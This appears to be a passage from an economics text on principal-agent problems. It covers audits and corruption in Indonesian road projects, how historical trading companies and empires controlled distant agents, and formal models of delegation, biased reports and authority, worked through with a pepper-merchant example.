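Even so, almost a fifth of the money was missing when an audit was certain. The auditors reported some problem in 90 per cent of villages, but most of the problems were procedural. Half the villages had not kept the daily expenditure ledger correctly, and 38 per cent had not followed the rules for buying materials. Such findings rarely proved theft. In the deterrence condition, p is the chance that the agent is punished for his misconduct, and it was well below one even when an audit was certain. Lagunes (2017) likewise distinguishes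 gathering information about officials from holding them responsible.

The results for village heads support this explanation. The audits had the most effect where the head faced re-election within two years, and so had more to lose from a public finding. Olken's estimates imply that only about 6 per cent of spending was missing in audited villages of this kind.

Officials may also have replaced some theft with jobs for their relatives. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than elsewhere. The average for all households was 30 per cent. The auditors did not check for family ties. Olken acknowledges that an official might hire relatives because they work harder, but he found no similar increase for workers with many other social connections, which makes favouritism more likely.

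The audits still saved more than they cost. Each cost $335 and reduced estimated theft by $468. Auditing a quarter or half of the villages might have achieved most of the benefit for less, though the experiment did not test this.

Olken also tried to strengthen local monitoring in villages he chose at random from both the audited and unaudited groups. Village heads had been able to choose who attended the accountability meetings, so he distributed 300 or 500 invitations in each village, and in some villages he added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but total missing expenditure fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The invitations did reduce missing wages, by 14 to 22 points, but had no measurable effect on missing materials. Workers stood to recover their own pay, whereas the benefit of a thicker layer of rock was spread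 across the whole village. Comment forms reduced missing expenditure only when schools handed them out. The replies were more favourable when neighbourhood heads did so.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a later paper also titled *Monitoring Corruption*, built on this experiment and found that the two methods interfered with each other. Participation substantially reduced missing expenditure in villages that were not expecting an audit, but had no effect in those that were. On this reading, participation had a small average effect because it worked only where villagers had nobody else to rely on.

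According to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt. Yet villages that scored better on the auditors' administrative checklist had less money missing by the engineers' measure, so the auditors' reports were informative. Olken warns that a single round of audits gave villages little time to build relationships with the auditors, and suggests that a permanent programme might need to rotate its auditors.

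### Wages and audits in Buenos Aires hospitals

The Indonesian experiment varied the chance of an audit but not the agents' pay. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, examined both in the public hospitals of Buenos Aires. The city had 33 such hospitals, and as *Transparencia y rendición de cuentas en los hospitales públicos de América Latina* (2000) explains, each bought its own supplies. In September 1996 the city's health department began to collect and compare the prices the hospitals paid. Di Tella and Schargrodsky followed the prices of basic goods that hardly differ in quality, so a hospital could not easily justify paying more than the others.

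Prices fell by 15 per cent in the first nine months of the crackdown, then rose again but remained 10 per cent below their previous level. Higher wages for purchasing staff made no difference in the first phase, when staff could expect the closest scrutiny, but were associated with lower prices later, when scrutiny was at an intermediate level.

The deterrence condition predicts this pattern. Suppose an officer can gain £50 by overpaying a supplier, and that dismissal would cost a badly paid officer £100 and a well-paid one £400. If there is no chance of detection, both cheat. If the chance is 90 per cent, their expected losses are £90 and £360, so neither cheats. If it is 25 per cent, the expected losses are £25 and £100, so only the well-paid officer stays honest. Wages therefore affect behaviour only when detection is possible but uncertain.

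This evidence is weaker than Olken's. The crackdown reached all the hospitals at once, so other changes in the market could have contributed to the fall in prices. Some officers may also have overpaid because they had not bothered to look for a cheaper supplier, and a comparison with other hospitals would have exposed that as readily as bribery. The later difference between well-paid and badly paid officers is harder to explain by market prices alone, although the better-paid ones may have been more capable buyers. *Pay for honesty*, a brief from the anti-corruption research centre U4 that draws on studies of public hospitals, concludes that raising wages is unlikely to work where officials expect to go unpunished, and recommends combining better pay with basic audits and prosecution.

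## How trading companies and empires managed without close monitoring

Olken's engineers could check a village road in Java by digging it up, but the directors of a seventeenth-century trading company had no comparable way to check on a distant post. They saw their overseas employees before they sailed and, if they survived, again when they came home. In between, the directors relied on letters, account books and the gossip of returning sailors. They therefore tried to hire people who would behave well unwatched, or to give them something to lose if they did not.

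### Oaths, withheld wages and long contracts at Hudson Bay

The Hudson's Bay Company, founded in 1670, bought furs at a few posts on the shore of Hudson Bay, under the direction of a committee in London. The committee worried most about private trade. An employee who bought furs for himself took business from the company, and might use the company's goods to do so.

*Covenant Servants* (Stephen, 2009) reproduces the oath that the men at York Fort swore on Christmas Eve 1718. They promised not to trade with the local people on their own account and to name anyone who did. A man who broke the oath would lose the wages the company owed him and pay for any damage.

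In 1776 John Agnew, a surgeon of about nineteen, signed a contract to serve the company for three years at £40 a year. If he broke it in any way, he would forfeit all the pay due to him and a further £80, and would also have to compensate the company for its losses. If he had drawn none of his pay by the end of the third year, he would have had £200 at stake, or five years' salary. On the day he arrived, only the £80 was at stake, and he may not have had that much money.

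Agnew also promised to report private traders both to the governor at the Bay and to the Committee in London, so the Committee could hear of private trade even if the governor was dishonest. Men returning home also brought information, but it was not always reliable, and governors worried that those with a grudge would tell malicious tales. The company could also catch private trade on its own ships, because private goods often had to travel in them. In 1728 the governor at York reported that he had seized illicit brandy from one.

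Most contracts ran for three to five years, whereas farm servants in Britain usually left their masters after one. Long terms saved on passages and kept experienced men at the posts. They also meant that a man could bargain for higher pay only once every few years, when his contract expired. When many contracts expired together in wartime, the men had the advantage. In 1705 Albany was the only post the French had not captured. Eighteen men there agreed to stay, none for less than £24 a year, more than twice a labourer's usual starting wage.

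Distance could also leave the company's governors and employees ill-informed. In 1682 Governor John Nixon complained from Albany that men were telling him their terms had expired, and that he could not check because London had not sent him the dates. In 1764 the surgeon at Albany asked to renew his contract at £48 a year, unaware that the Seven Years War had ended and wages had fallen. The Committee replaced him with a man who cost £36.

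The threat of dismissal was weakest against the people the company most needed. George Geyer governed Port Nelson after the French took the company's posts on James Bay in 1686. Returning employees accused him of hiding beaver skins to ship home for himself. The Committee told him it knew of the complaints but had decided to overlook them. It obtained a royal commission for him and gave him £100 a year from 1690 to 1692, while he kept asking to come home. Stephen compares this with the advice of William Fleetwood, a moralist of the time, who thought a master might reform a valued servant by hinting at his faults but might ruin him by exposing them. The Committee may have been following that advice, but it had little choice, because it had nobody equally experienced to send.

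Even a decision to dismiss an agent might not take effect. In 1682 the Committee raised the salary of its warehouse-keeper at Moose to £70. A few weeks later it suspected him of helping a relative plan a rival expedition, and wrote to recall him. The ship carrying the letter sank. Returning employees then spoke well of him, the Committee changed its mind, and by 1685 he commanded Port Nelson.

The company also changed where it recruited. *Masters and Servants*, Moreau's (2021) review of Stephen's book, describes how the company found a reliable and cheap supply of men in the Orkney Islands, the last port of call before the Atlantic. Recruiting from one small community can encourage honesty, because a man who steals must eventually go home to neighbours who may want jobs with the same employer. But the company also had practical reasons for choosing Orkney. Carlos and Nicholas note that naval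 press gangs had made men scarce in London during the wars with France, and that the northern route was safer. They suggest that having Orkney men at the posts may also have reduced quarrels among the small groups living at close quarters there.

The company relied more on money to manage its senior men. According to a University of Oxford case study, chief factors, who ran the posts, received generous yearly rewards, partly to discourage private trade. Carlos and Nicholas regard these arrangements as a deliberate strategy. Stephen, in his thesis *Masters and servants*, sees less design in them and describes the company as patching together experiments and expedients. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can arrive at a workable system by trial and error. Geyer's case suggests, however, that the company succeeded partly because it tolerated some private trade by people it could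 not replace.

### Bonds in the Royal African Company

The Royal African Company, which received a monopoly on English trade with West Africa in 1672, relied much more on bonds. Its main business was transporting enslaved Africans to the West Indies, so serving it well meant buying and delivering people efficiently. Its agents on the coast, called factors, ran fifteen to twenty forts. They could steal goods, falsify prices, or sell captives to "interlopers", who traded despite the monopoly.

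John Carter, the Royal African Company's factor at Whydah in the 1680s, deposited £1,000 in London as security and received double a factor's normal pay (Norton 2015, *Principal Agent Relations and the Decline of the Royal African Company*). Deposits of this size meant that the company's agents had something to lose, but they also reduced the number of candidates, because only people of a certain social and economic standing could raise the money (Ruderman and van Waijenburg 2023, *(Un)principled agents*).

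The company then lost many of them to disease. High death rates produced constant turnover and desertion, and factors who were risking their lives felt that the company owed them something. They also had less reason to protect their future pay. Dismissal would have cost the representative in the earlier example £441. If he had faced a one-in-four chance of dying each year, it would have cost him only about £95. Mortality weakened bonds less than it weakened the threat of dismissal, because the company could keep the deposit even if a factor died before it discovered his fraud. But it also forced the company to keep finding new recruits who could afford a bond.

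Economic historians disagree about how well the bonds worked. In *Bonding and the Agency Problem*, Carlos (1994) studied the years 1672 to 1691 and found a functioning market for managers' bonds. She argues that the company designed its contracts well and that earlier historians greatly overstated how often managers cheated. In her view, the main weakness was that the charter imposed a head-office structure that kept the company from developing trust between superiors and subordinates.

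In a later, less favourable case, James Phipps, who rose to be Agent-General in charge of all the Royal African Company's West African trade, had a secret partnership with William Baillie, its chief at Whydah. *James Phipps of the Royal African Company* describes how the two obtained trade goods from the company and from its most formidable rival, the London slave trader Humphry Morice. They exchanged the goods for enslaved people, whom they sold to Brazilian ships or to their own employer. The company recalled Phipps in 1723.

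*A Secret Triangle Trade* draws on Baillie's secret letterbook and Morice's papers to argue that historians have put too much faith in bonds. One ring cannot show how common such fraud was, and this one operated decades after the period Carlos studied. But it shows how a bond can fail when a superior and his subordinate cheat together. Neither will report the other, so the company never learns that it has grounds to keep the money. The private traders had agency problems too. Baillie died deep in debt to Morice, who had advanced him large quantities of goods and could not supervise him either.

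The company also responded by using its ships' captains to inspect its factors. In 1698 Parliament opened the trade to any English merchant who paid a 10 per cent duty, which gave factors many more people to collude with. Ruderman and van Waijenburg coded the commands in 292 letters of instruction that the company gave its captains between 1685 and 1706. The earlier letters dealt with cheating by captains, who might report living captives as dead and sell them privately. To collect his bonus, a ship's surgeon had to certify each death. From June 1700 the company also told captains in these letters to watch the factors, write down any dealings with rivals and be ready to confirm their notes on oath.

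This cost little, since the captains were sailing to the forts anyway. However, the captains were hired for the voyage and posted no bonds, so a factor might have been able to bribe them easily. The letters contain the company's orders but not their results, and Ruderman and van Waijenburg say they cannot measure how effective the orders were. The company had almost left the slave trade by the early 1730s.

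Better reports would not have settled every dispute. When superiors at the company's coastal headquarters asked the factor Richard Thelwall why a building had gone unrepaired, he replied that he had sent men at once and the house was finished, but the corn store needed more poles and thatch. He said that if he stripped the old roof before they were ready, rain might wash away the walls. His superiors knew about the delay, but they could not easily tell whether he had a good reason for it. Norton uses such exchanges to argue that principals and agents dispute what facts mean as well as whether they are true.

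He also suggests why the company adapted so poorly. It was itself an agent of the crown and had to defend its monopoly in London, so it kept up costly forts and sold captives to planters on long credit. These policies helped build the empire but lost money for shareholders. Other historians put more weight on competition from interlopers or the loss of the monopoly, so the company's dishonest factors were at most part of the reason for its failure.

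### Private trade as a privilege in the East India companies

The English East India Company, by contrast, let its employees trade privately. *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (Hejeebu, 2005) argues that this permission, together with dismissal, made the company's contracts work, and that salaries and the bonds recruits posted served little purpose.

Allowing private trade could help satisfy the deterrence condition. Employees used the company's resources in their own trade, so a man who lost his post could lose a profitable business along with a modest salary. The privilege cost the directors much less than an equally valuable salary would have. Holmström and Milgrom's argument for banning private trade is weaker when employees fear dismissal because they would lose that trade.

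The arrangement had drawbacks for the company, because employees divided their time between the two trades and took resources from one for the other. The threat of dismissal could deter gross neglect, but a man could still give the company's cargoes a little less care than his own. Emily Erikson and Peter Bearman, in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (2006), traced the voyages of the company's ships from 1601 to 1833. They found that captains seeking private profit from trade within Asia had unintentionally joined its ports into a dense trading network. Behavior the directors regarded as misconduct may therefore have benefited trade more widely. Norton adds that the company at times reduced competition from interlopers by bringing private trade into its official channels, which the Royal African Company never managed to do.

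In the Dutch East India Company, the most effective way to limit desertion depended on how the company treated employees' private trade. In *Agents with Principles*, Wezel and Ruef (2017) studied the records of more than half a million seafarers who served between 1700 and 1796. Monitoring reduced desertion when the company subordinated private trade to its chain of command, but social bonds among the men were more effective when it gave private trade priority over that chain. One plausible reason is that officers have less authority, and less interest in supervising, once everyone on board is trading for himself.

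Desertion is a useful measure because the company would almost certainly notice a missing sailor. The finding may not extend to embezzlement, which is easier to hide and which close comrades might help one another conceal.

Threatening to withdraw a privilege also becomes less effective if employees can get the same thing elsewhere. Julia Adams made this argument about the Dutch company in *Principals and Agents, Colonialists and Company Men* (1996). The growth of English trade in Asia in the eighteenth century gave Dutch employees other trading partners and other ways to send their profits home. The directors' control weakened because their employees had less to fear from them.

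### Shared punishment among the Maghribi traders

The threat of dismissal does little to deter an agent from cheating if a rival merchant will hire him the next month. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif argued that the Maghribi traders solved this problem by punishing cheats together. They were Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and served as one another's agents in distant ports. In Greif's account, they hired only members of the group, passed on news of misconduct in their letters, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member until he made amends. Many of their letters survive in the Cairo Geniza, a store of discarded papers in a synagogue in Old Cairo.

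Merchants can pay an agent less to keep him honest if they all refuse to hire agents who cheat. Suppose an agent with ten years left to work can steal £200, and his merchant is sure to find out at once. If only that merchant punishes him, he finds an equally good post after two years. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the merchant must pay him about £115 a year above his next best income to keep him honest. If every merchant refuses to hire him again, an extra £33 a year is enough.

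Greif argues in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993) that even a merchant who has lost nothing to a cheat has a selfish reason to join the boycott against him, provided he expects the other merchants to join too. An agent with a clean record expects others to hire him when his present job ends, and he would lose that prospect by stealing. A known cheat has already lost it, so even if he offers to work for less, an employer would have to pay him more than an agent with a clean record to make stealing unattractive.

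Greif's best-known example is Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem whom other traders accused of embezzlement around 1055. Merchants as far away as Sicily broke off business with him and resumed it only after he compensated the victim.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie rejected this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They argued that the traders used courts and formal legal agreements, and did business with people outside the supposed coalition. They also reread the cases Greif cited and concluded that none showed a coalition acting together. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the Maghribi case is not evidence that a close-knit group can do without public courts.

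Greif replied the same year, in *The Maghribi Traders: A Reappraisal?*, that the legal system played only a marginal part in disputes between merchants and their overseas agents, and that many of the lawsuits his critics cited had nothing to do with long-distance trade.

The disagreement is partly about how to read damaged and ambiguous letters, but more letters might not settle it. An effective threat of a boycott or lawsuit rarely has to be carried out, so finding few of either is weak evidence that they were unimportant. The two could also have worked together, with courts settling what an agent owed and merchants deciding whether to trust him again. Greif's model shows that shared punishment can keep agents honest if news travels and merchants expect each other to act on it, but scholars still dispute whether it did so among the Maghribis.

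### Settlers as a check on colonial governors

Governments had distant agents too. When the English crown allowed private merchants to found colonies in America, it knew little about the land and had few officials to supervise anyone there. Gailmard's *Agents of Empire* treats the crown as a principal and the colonisers as its agents. The crown set the terms in letters patent, royal grants that English courts would enforce against the crown itself.

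The early grants let colonists run their internal affairs for long periods and keep all but a small share of what they produced, which made them close to residual claimants. Nobody in London knew how to make money in America, so the crown let the colonists, who might find out, keep most of the gain. The construction firm in Prendergast's example gave its manager in Armenia discretion and a share of the profit for much the same reason. The courts would hold the crown to its promise, so colonists could invest with less fear that the crown would later take the proceeds.

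The grants also required a governor to share the power to make laws and raise taxes with a council or an elected assembly. A governor who took too much would hurt the colonists first, and they could see what he did because they lived under his rule. An assembly could resist him without waiting for orders from London, which gave the crown a check on its governors that it could not have provided itself.

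An assembly reliably oversaw a governor only when its interests matched the crown's. The crown wanted colonial produce to go to England, but many colonists preferred to trade freely with other nations. Planters and merchants had good reason to expose a governor who overtaxed them, but little reason to expose one who ignored their smuggling. Because property-owning colonists chose the assemblies, the assemblies were also unlikely to complain about harm to enslaved or Indigenous people.

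When the crown later tried to tighten its control, the interests that its own grants had created resisted, including a large class of merchants and planters. The crown placed a new imperial hierarchy on top of the old colonial institutions, but the officials in that hierarchy were also agents with their own aims. Gailmard argues that the old and new institutions reinforced each other, so that powerful assemblies lasted throughout the colonial period and shaped the separation of powers in the US Constitution.

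It is harder to show that the crown chose this arrangement for the incentives it created. Gailmard acknowledges that historians agree nobody planned the English empire, which grew out of private ventures whose backers lobbied for their grants. A weak crown may simply have conceded what merchants demanded. Gailmard replies that only the crown could issue the grants, and that at first it could in principle have governed without local consent. This shows that the crown had a legal choice but doesn't establish its motives.

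Hill studied British governors in a later period, using their salaries from 1864 to 1911. If London was paying efficiency wages, a telegraph line to the colony should have allowed it to pay a smaller premium, because it could dismiss a governor sooner after misconduct. Hill tested this using the spread of the telegraph and concluded that London relied mainly on a form of residual claimancy instead. Salaries are indirect evidence, because governments revise official pay slowly and for many reasons. But the conclusion fits the older American pattern, in which giving local people a stake in the colony and a say in its government helped deter misconduct, as a high salary was supposed to do.

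### Why trust is hard to extend

Most of these arrangements worked best with a limited group of people. The Hudson's Bay Company could recruit from Orkney because it needed few men. The governor of Albany wanted only 40 men in 1703, and had 35 after the ships left. The Royal African Company had to find men who could post a large bond and were willing to risk an early death. As Greif describes it, the threat of a Maghribi boycott could deter only agents whose livelihood depended on the group.

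An employer that outgrows the community it knows can end up with a less trustworthy workforce, as an invented example shows. Suppose 60 per cent of the men in a familiar community are trustworthy, against 20 per cent of applicants elsewhere. Suppose also that 90 per cent of trustworthy men pass a reference check, as do 20 per cent of the rest. Of those who pass, about 87 per cent will be trustworthy in the familiar community and 53 per cent elsewhere. If the community has 100 men, about 62 will pass. An employer that needs 60 men can hire them all from the community, but one that needs 600 must find most of them elsewhere, and only about 56 per cent of its workforce will be trustworthy.

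Better references would help, but they also depend on people whose judgement the employer trusts. An employer can instead give more responsibility to the few people it already knows, but then risks becoming as dependent on them as the Committee was on Geyer.

The East India companies and the English crown came to use far more agents than their directors and ministers could know personally. They managed this largely by giving agents valuable rights, which attracted people the directors and ministers had never met and did not need to trust. Those rights also gave agents their own income or power, so Dutch employees could take their trade to the English, and colonial assemblies could resist the crown that had authorised them.

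## Which decisions to hand over, and how information changes the choice

A company that gives its overseas representatives valuable rights must still choose which of its own decisions to hand over to them. A representative knows the port better than the directors do but wants something slightly different. Economists use "bias" to mean the gap between the decision he prefers and the one the directors would prefer if they knew the same facts.

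### Deciding without the facts, or delegating

Suppose a merchant must decide how much pepper his ship should bring home. The right amount, θ, depends on the harvest and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 tons, or 0 to 1 in units of 100 tons. His representative can see the harvest, but a pepper dealer pays the representative a commission, so he always wants to buy 20 tons more than the right amount, which is a bias, b, of 0.2. The ship has room for 120 tons.

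Models of this choice usually assume squared losses. If the ship brings home d, the merchant loses (d − θ)², so an error of 20 tons costs four times as much as an error of 10. A merchant with no news of the harvest does best to order the average, 50 tons. His expected loss is then the variance of what he does not know:

v = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

A representative with a free hand buys θ + b. He is wrong by 20 tons every time, so the merchant loses b², or 0.04. The merchant should delegate if

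b² < v

In this example, that means the merchant should delegate to anyone whose bias is below about 29 tons. The rule applies to each decision separately, so he might leave the pepper to his representative but set the date of the ship's return himself, because he knows when the London sales take place.

The expected loss from delegation is larger if the merchant is unsure of the representative's bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 40 tons, the average is still 20, but the expected loss doubles to 0.08 because the loss grows with the square of the error. The merchant may also know things that the representative does not, such as London prices. If w is the variance of what the representative does not know, the expected loss from delegation is b² + w. Sending him the prices lowers w and makes delegation more attractive. This fits the finding of Bloom and colleagues that plant managers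 had more autonomy where software gave them more of the company's data.

### What a biased report is worth

The merchant could instead keep the decision and ask the representative how much pepper to order. If the merchant believed every report, a representative who knew that 30 tons was right would write 50. The merchant would learn to discount the reports, and the representative would then exaggerate further.

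Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information the agent still conveys. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, the agent in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. The pepper example allows at most two intervals. The representative reports either "under 10 tons", and the merchant orders 5, or "over 10 tons", and the merchant orders 55. If exactly 10 tons is right, the representative would like 30, which is midway between the two orders, so he is indifferent between them. If less than 10 is right he prefers the order of 5, and if more is right he prefers 55, so he has no reason to lie.

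To keep the representative honest at each boundary, every interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 80 tons here. A third interval therefore does not fit. The truth falls in an interval of length L with probability L, and the variance within it is L²/12, so the merchant's expected loss is

(0.1³ + 0.9³)/12 ≈ 0.061

This is better than ordering blind but worse than delegating. It is also the best outcome that reports can produce. There is always another equilibrium in which the merchant ignores the reports and the representative has no reason to make them informative. The representative is also worse off than if he could commit to telling the truth, with an expected loss of about 0.101 instead of 0.04.

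Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a principal does better to delegate than to ask for reports, as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the pepper example, asking for reports is never the merchant's best choice. Reports carry information only while the bias is below 25 tons, and throughout that range the merchant loses less by delegating than by asking for them. Once the bias passes 29 tons, the merchant should keep the decision, but reports are already worthless at that point.

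The advantage of delegation depends on the kind of decision. *Accept or Reject* finds that when a choice has only two options, such as whether to approve a project, an uninformed principal who takes the agent's advice can get the same outcome as one who delegates. The agent recommends approval whenever he wants it, and the principal follows the recommendation because recommended projects are good enough on average.

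The choice also depends on how the agent gets his information. So far the representative has seen the harvest without effort, but Deimen and Szalay (2017) consider an expert who chooses what to learn. If he has the authority to decide, he finds out which decision suits him best and takes it. If he has to persuade the principal, he may instead gather information that is equally useful to both, and in those cases the principal does better to take his advice than to delegate.

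Reports are far more valuable if the agent cannot falsify them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models in which agents can say anything from models in which they can withhold information but not lie. Suppose the representative has a harvest record that the merchant can authenticate. If the merchant knows that the representative has it, he can respond to silence by ordering no pepper at all. The representative then does better by sending the record, which lets the merchant order the right amount. An authenticated record can therefore reduce the merchant's loss from 0.083 to zero, compared with 0.061 at best for a telegraph that carries only the representative's unverified claims.

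### Discretion within limits

The merchant can also let the representative choose, but only within limits. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, trace the study of such limits to Holmström's 1984 work. In Holmström's delegation problem, the principal chooses a set of permitted decisions, and the agent picks the one he likes best.

Because the representative always wants too much pepper, the merchant needs only an upper limit, k. When the limit does not bind, the representative buys 20 tons too much. When it does, he buys k. The expected loss is

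b²(k − b) + [(1 − k)³ + b³]/3

The derivative of the loss with respect to k is b² − (1 − k)², which equals zero when k = 1 − b. The best limit is therefore 80 tons, and the loss falls to b² − 4b³/3, or about 0.029. The limit binds when the right amount is above 60 tons. The right amount then averages 80 tons, so the representative buys what the merchant would have ordered knowing only that the harvest was good.

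The table compares the merchant's expected loss under each arrangement.

| Bias | Merchant decides with no report | Merchant decides after a report | Representative decides freely | Representative decides within the best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tons | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 10 tons | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 20 tons | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 30 tons | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
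| 50 tons | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Under the b² < v rule, a merchant whose agent has a bias of 30 tons would keep the decision, but he would do better to delegate it with a limit of 70 tons. When the bias is 50 tons, the best limit is so tight that it always binds, and the result is the same as if the merchant ordered 50 tons himself. A badly chosen limit can be worse than none. With a bias of 20 tons, a limit of 50 tons leads to a loss of about 0.056, which is larger than the loss with no limit.

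A limit of this kind is easy to enforce from a distance. The merchant can weigh the pepper when the ship docks without knowing anything about the harvest. Spending ceilings work the same way, as do permissions that restrict which tools an AI agent may use.

Simple limits are not always best. In *Relational Delegation* (2004), Alonso and Matouschek model one long-lived principal dealing with a series of agents, and find that discretion up to a threshold is optimal when the bias is small. Anesi and Seidmann show that the best set of permitted decisions differs in structure from Holmström's when the facts can take only a limited number of values, but approaches it as that number grows.

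Dessein found that letting an agent propose a decision but keeping the right to veto it usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict between them is extreme. This is probably because an agent who fears refusal adjusts his proposal to avoid it, so the proposal no longer reflects everything he knows. A fixed limit does not have this drawback when the right amount is well below it, because the representative knows that the merchant will not interfere.

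Dessein also identified cases in which the principal should hand the decision to an intermediary. Suppose the representative's bias is 30 tons and the merchant gives the decision to a supervisor whose own bias is 15. The representative tells the supervisor more than he would tell the merchant, because the supervisor's interests are closer to his own. The merchant's expected loss is about 0.066, which is lower than if he decided himself or let the representative decide without limits. The best fixed limit would reduce the loss to 0.054, but the merchant can set it only if he knows the bias fairly well.

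### Why better information can move authority either way

Under the b² < v rule, technology that gives the merchant facts about the port lowers v and so favours central decisions. Technology that lets the merchant see what the representative does favours delegation, because it lowers the representative's effective bias, b.

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains why decisions may move to the centre even when there is no conflict of interest. In his model, workers learn to solve common problems and pass unusual ones up to specialists. Suppose a merchant's representative meets 30 unusual legal disputes a year. Training him to settle them would cost £60 a year, while referring each one to a lawyer in London costs £5, mostly in delay. Referring all 30 would cost £150, so it is cheaper to train him. If a telegraph reduces the cost of each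 referral to £1, the total falls to £30, and the merchant should have London settle them. If a good handbook then cuts the cost of training to £20, the representative should settle them himself again.

*Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (2006) extends this approach to an economy whose workers differ in skill. It finds that cheaper knowledge and cheaper communication have opposite effects on how firms organise work. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of such models, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg write that the evidence is at an early stage but so far supports many of the models' main implications.

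Monitoring models explain the pull towards delegation. Suppose the dealer's commission would lead an unwatched representative to buy too much by B, but he also expects a penalty that grows with the square of his error. He chooses d to minimise

(d − θ − B)² + m(d − θ)²

Here m is the chance that the merchant discovers the error multiplied by the severity of the penalty. The representative does best to buy θ + B/(1 + m), so his effective bias is B/(1 + m). If B is 30 tons and an inspector raises m from 0 to 0.5, the bias falls to 20 tons.

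The next table leaves out reports and limits, and supposes that independent news from the port would reduce v to 0.03.

| What the merchant has | v | b² | Who should decide | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither inspector nor news | 0.083 | 0.090 | Merchant | 0.083 |
| Inspector only | 0.083 | 0.040 | Representative | 0.040 |
| News only | 0.030 | 0.090 | Merchant | 0.030 |
| Both | 0.030 | 0.040 | Merchant | 0.030 |

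A merchant who hires the inspector should hand the decision to his agent, and if he later gets the news, he should take the decision back. He gains both times, so we can't tell whether a principal is better off just from the direction in which authority shifts. Once the merchant has the news and decides for himself, the inspector adds nothing to this decision and is worth keeping only to prevent other misconduct.

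The same information can have either effect, depending on when it arrives. If an independent harvest report reaches London before the merchant places his order, it lowers v. If it arrives a year later, it is too late for that order, but it shows how far the representative went wrong and makes it possible to penalise him. Speeding up the report can therefore turn evidence for an audit into information for a central decision. Studies of railways, the telegraph and on-board computers have tested which effect is stronger in practice.

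An inspector who records only what the representative did has less effect, because a good harvest may have justified a large purchase. The merchant can still learn something from the average purchase over several years. If purchases over nine years average 20 tons more than the merchant expected, the excess is about two standard errors, which good harvests are unlikely to explain, provided that the merchant is right about what a normal harvest is.

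If the merchant trades at several ports, he might want to keep the decisions in London so that his ships do not all bring home pepper. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008) shows that this argument can fail even when coordination is extremely important. The more a firm's divisions need to coordinate, the better their managers communicate with one another and the worse they communicate with headquarters, which may then coordinate badly because it has poor information. Giving an agent control of one activity may also improve his reports about a complementary one, as in the model in *Shared Control and Strategic Communication* (Alonso 2009).

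### Formal authority, real authority and initiative

The models so far treat the right to decide and effective control over the decision as the same thing. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate them, calling the first formal authority and the second real authority. A principal who knows nothing about the options will approve whatever a better-informed agent recommends, if their interests are not too far apart. The agent then has real authority without formal authority.

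In their model, neither side starts with the facts. The agent learns about the possible projects with probability e, which depends on his effort, and the principal does so with probability E. If the principal holds formal authority and is informed, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, she approves his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. Her expected payoff, before the cost of finding out, is

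E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

The agent gets a private benefit b from his own favourite project (b is not his bias in this model) and only βb on average from the principal's favourite. His search matters only when she is uninformed, so he searches until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − E)b, where E is the probability that she is informed. He therefore searches less when she is more likely to know enough to overrule him.

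If the agent has formal authority, an informed principal can only make suggestions, which the agent follows when he has found nothing better. The agent's return to further search is then (1 − βE)b. This is larger than the (1 − E)b he would get if the principal had formal authority, so he searches harder.

Suppose the merchant's best venture is worth £100 to him, and the representative's favourite is worth £80 to him on average. The merchant's favourite gives the representative a quarter of the benefit he would get from his own. When nobody monitors him, the representative finds a venture 80 per cent of the time. If his return from searching falls, his effort falls in proportion. The merchant's information costs nothing.

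| Chance that the merchant is informed | Representative's chance of finding a venture if the merchant can overrule him | Merchant's payoff | Representative's chance if the merchant cannot overrule him | Merchant's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | £64 | 80% | £64 |
| 20% | 64% | £61 | 76% | £66 |
| 50% | 40% | £66 | 70% | £71 |
| 80% | 16% | £83 | 64% | £80 |

A merchant who can overrule his representative loses £3 when his chance of being informed rises from zero to 20 per cent, even though the information is free, because the representative searches less. If the representative had kept searching as hard as before, the merchant would have gained about £7. At 20 per cent, the merchant would do better to pass on what he knows and give up the right to overrule. At 80 per cent, he is so likely to be informed that the representative's initiative hardly matters, and he should keep the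 decision. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect principals to keep decisions about the activities they know best from experience.

Aghion and Tirole reconcile this with the monitoring models, in which closer checking improves conduct, by explaining that those models concern actions both sides know in advance to be wrong, such as embezzlement. In their own model, the agent's job is to discover what should be done, and he gains less from his discoveries when the principal intervenes. A merchant who sends an inspector to count the silver can expect less theft, but if he also uses the inspector's letters to choose the ventures himself, his representative may stop looking for new ones.

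An agent may also tell the principal less if she can use the information to overrule him. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate volunteers what he already knows only if β is greater than e. The representative in the table would keep quiet at a 20 per cent chance of being overruled, since β is 0.25 and e is 0.64. If he had the right to decide, he would gain from making the merchant better informed, because the merchant could then suggest a venture when the representative had found none. This result can reverse when the two sides' interests are close and communication is costly.

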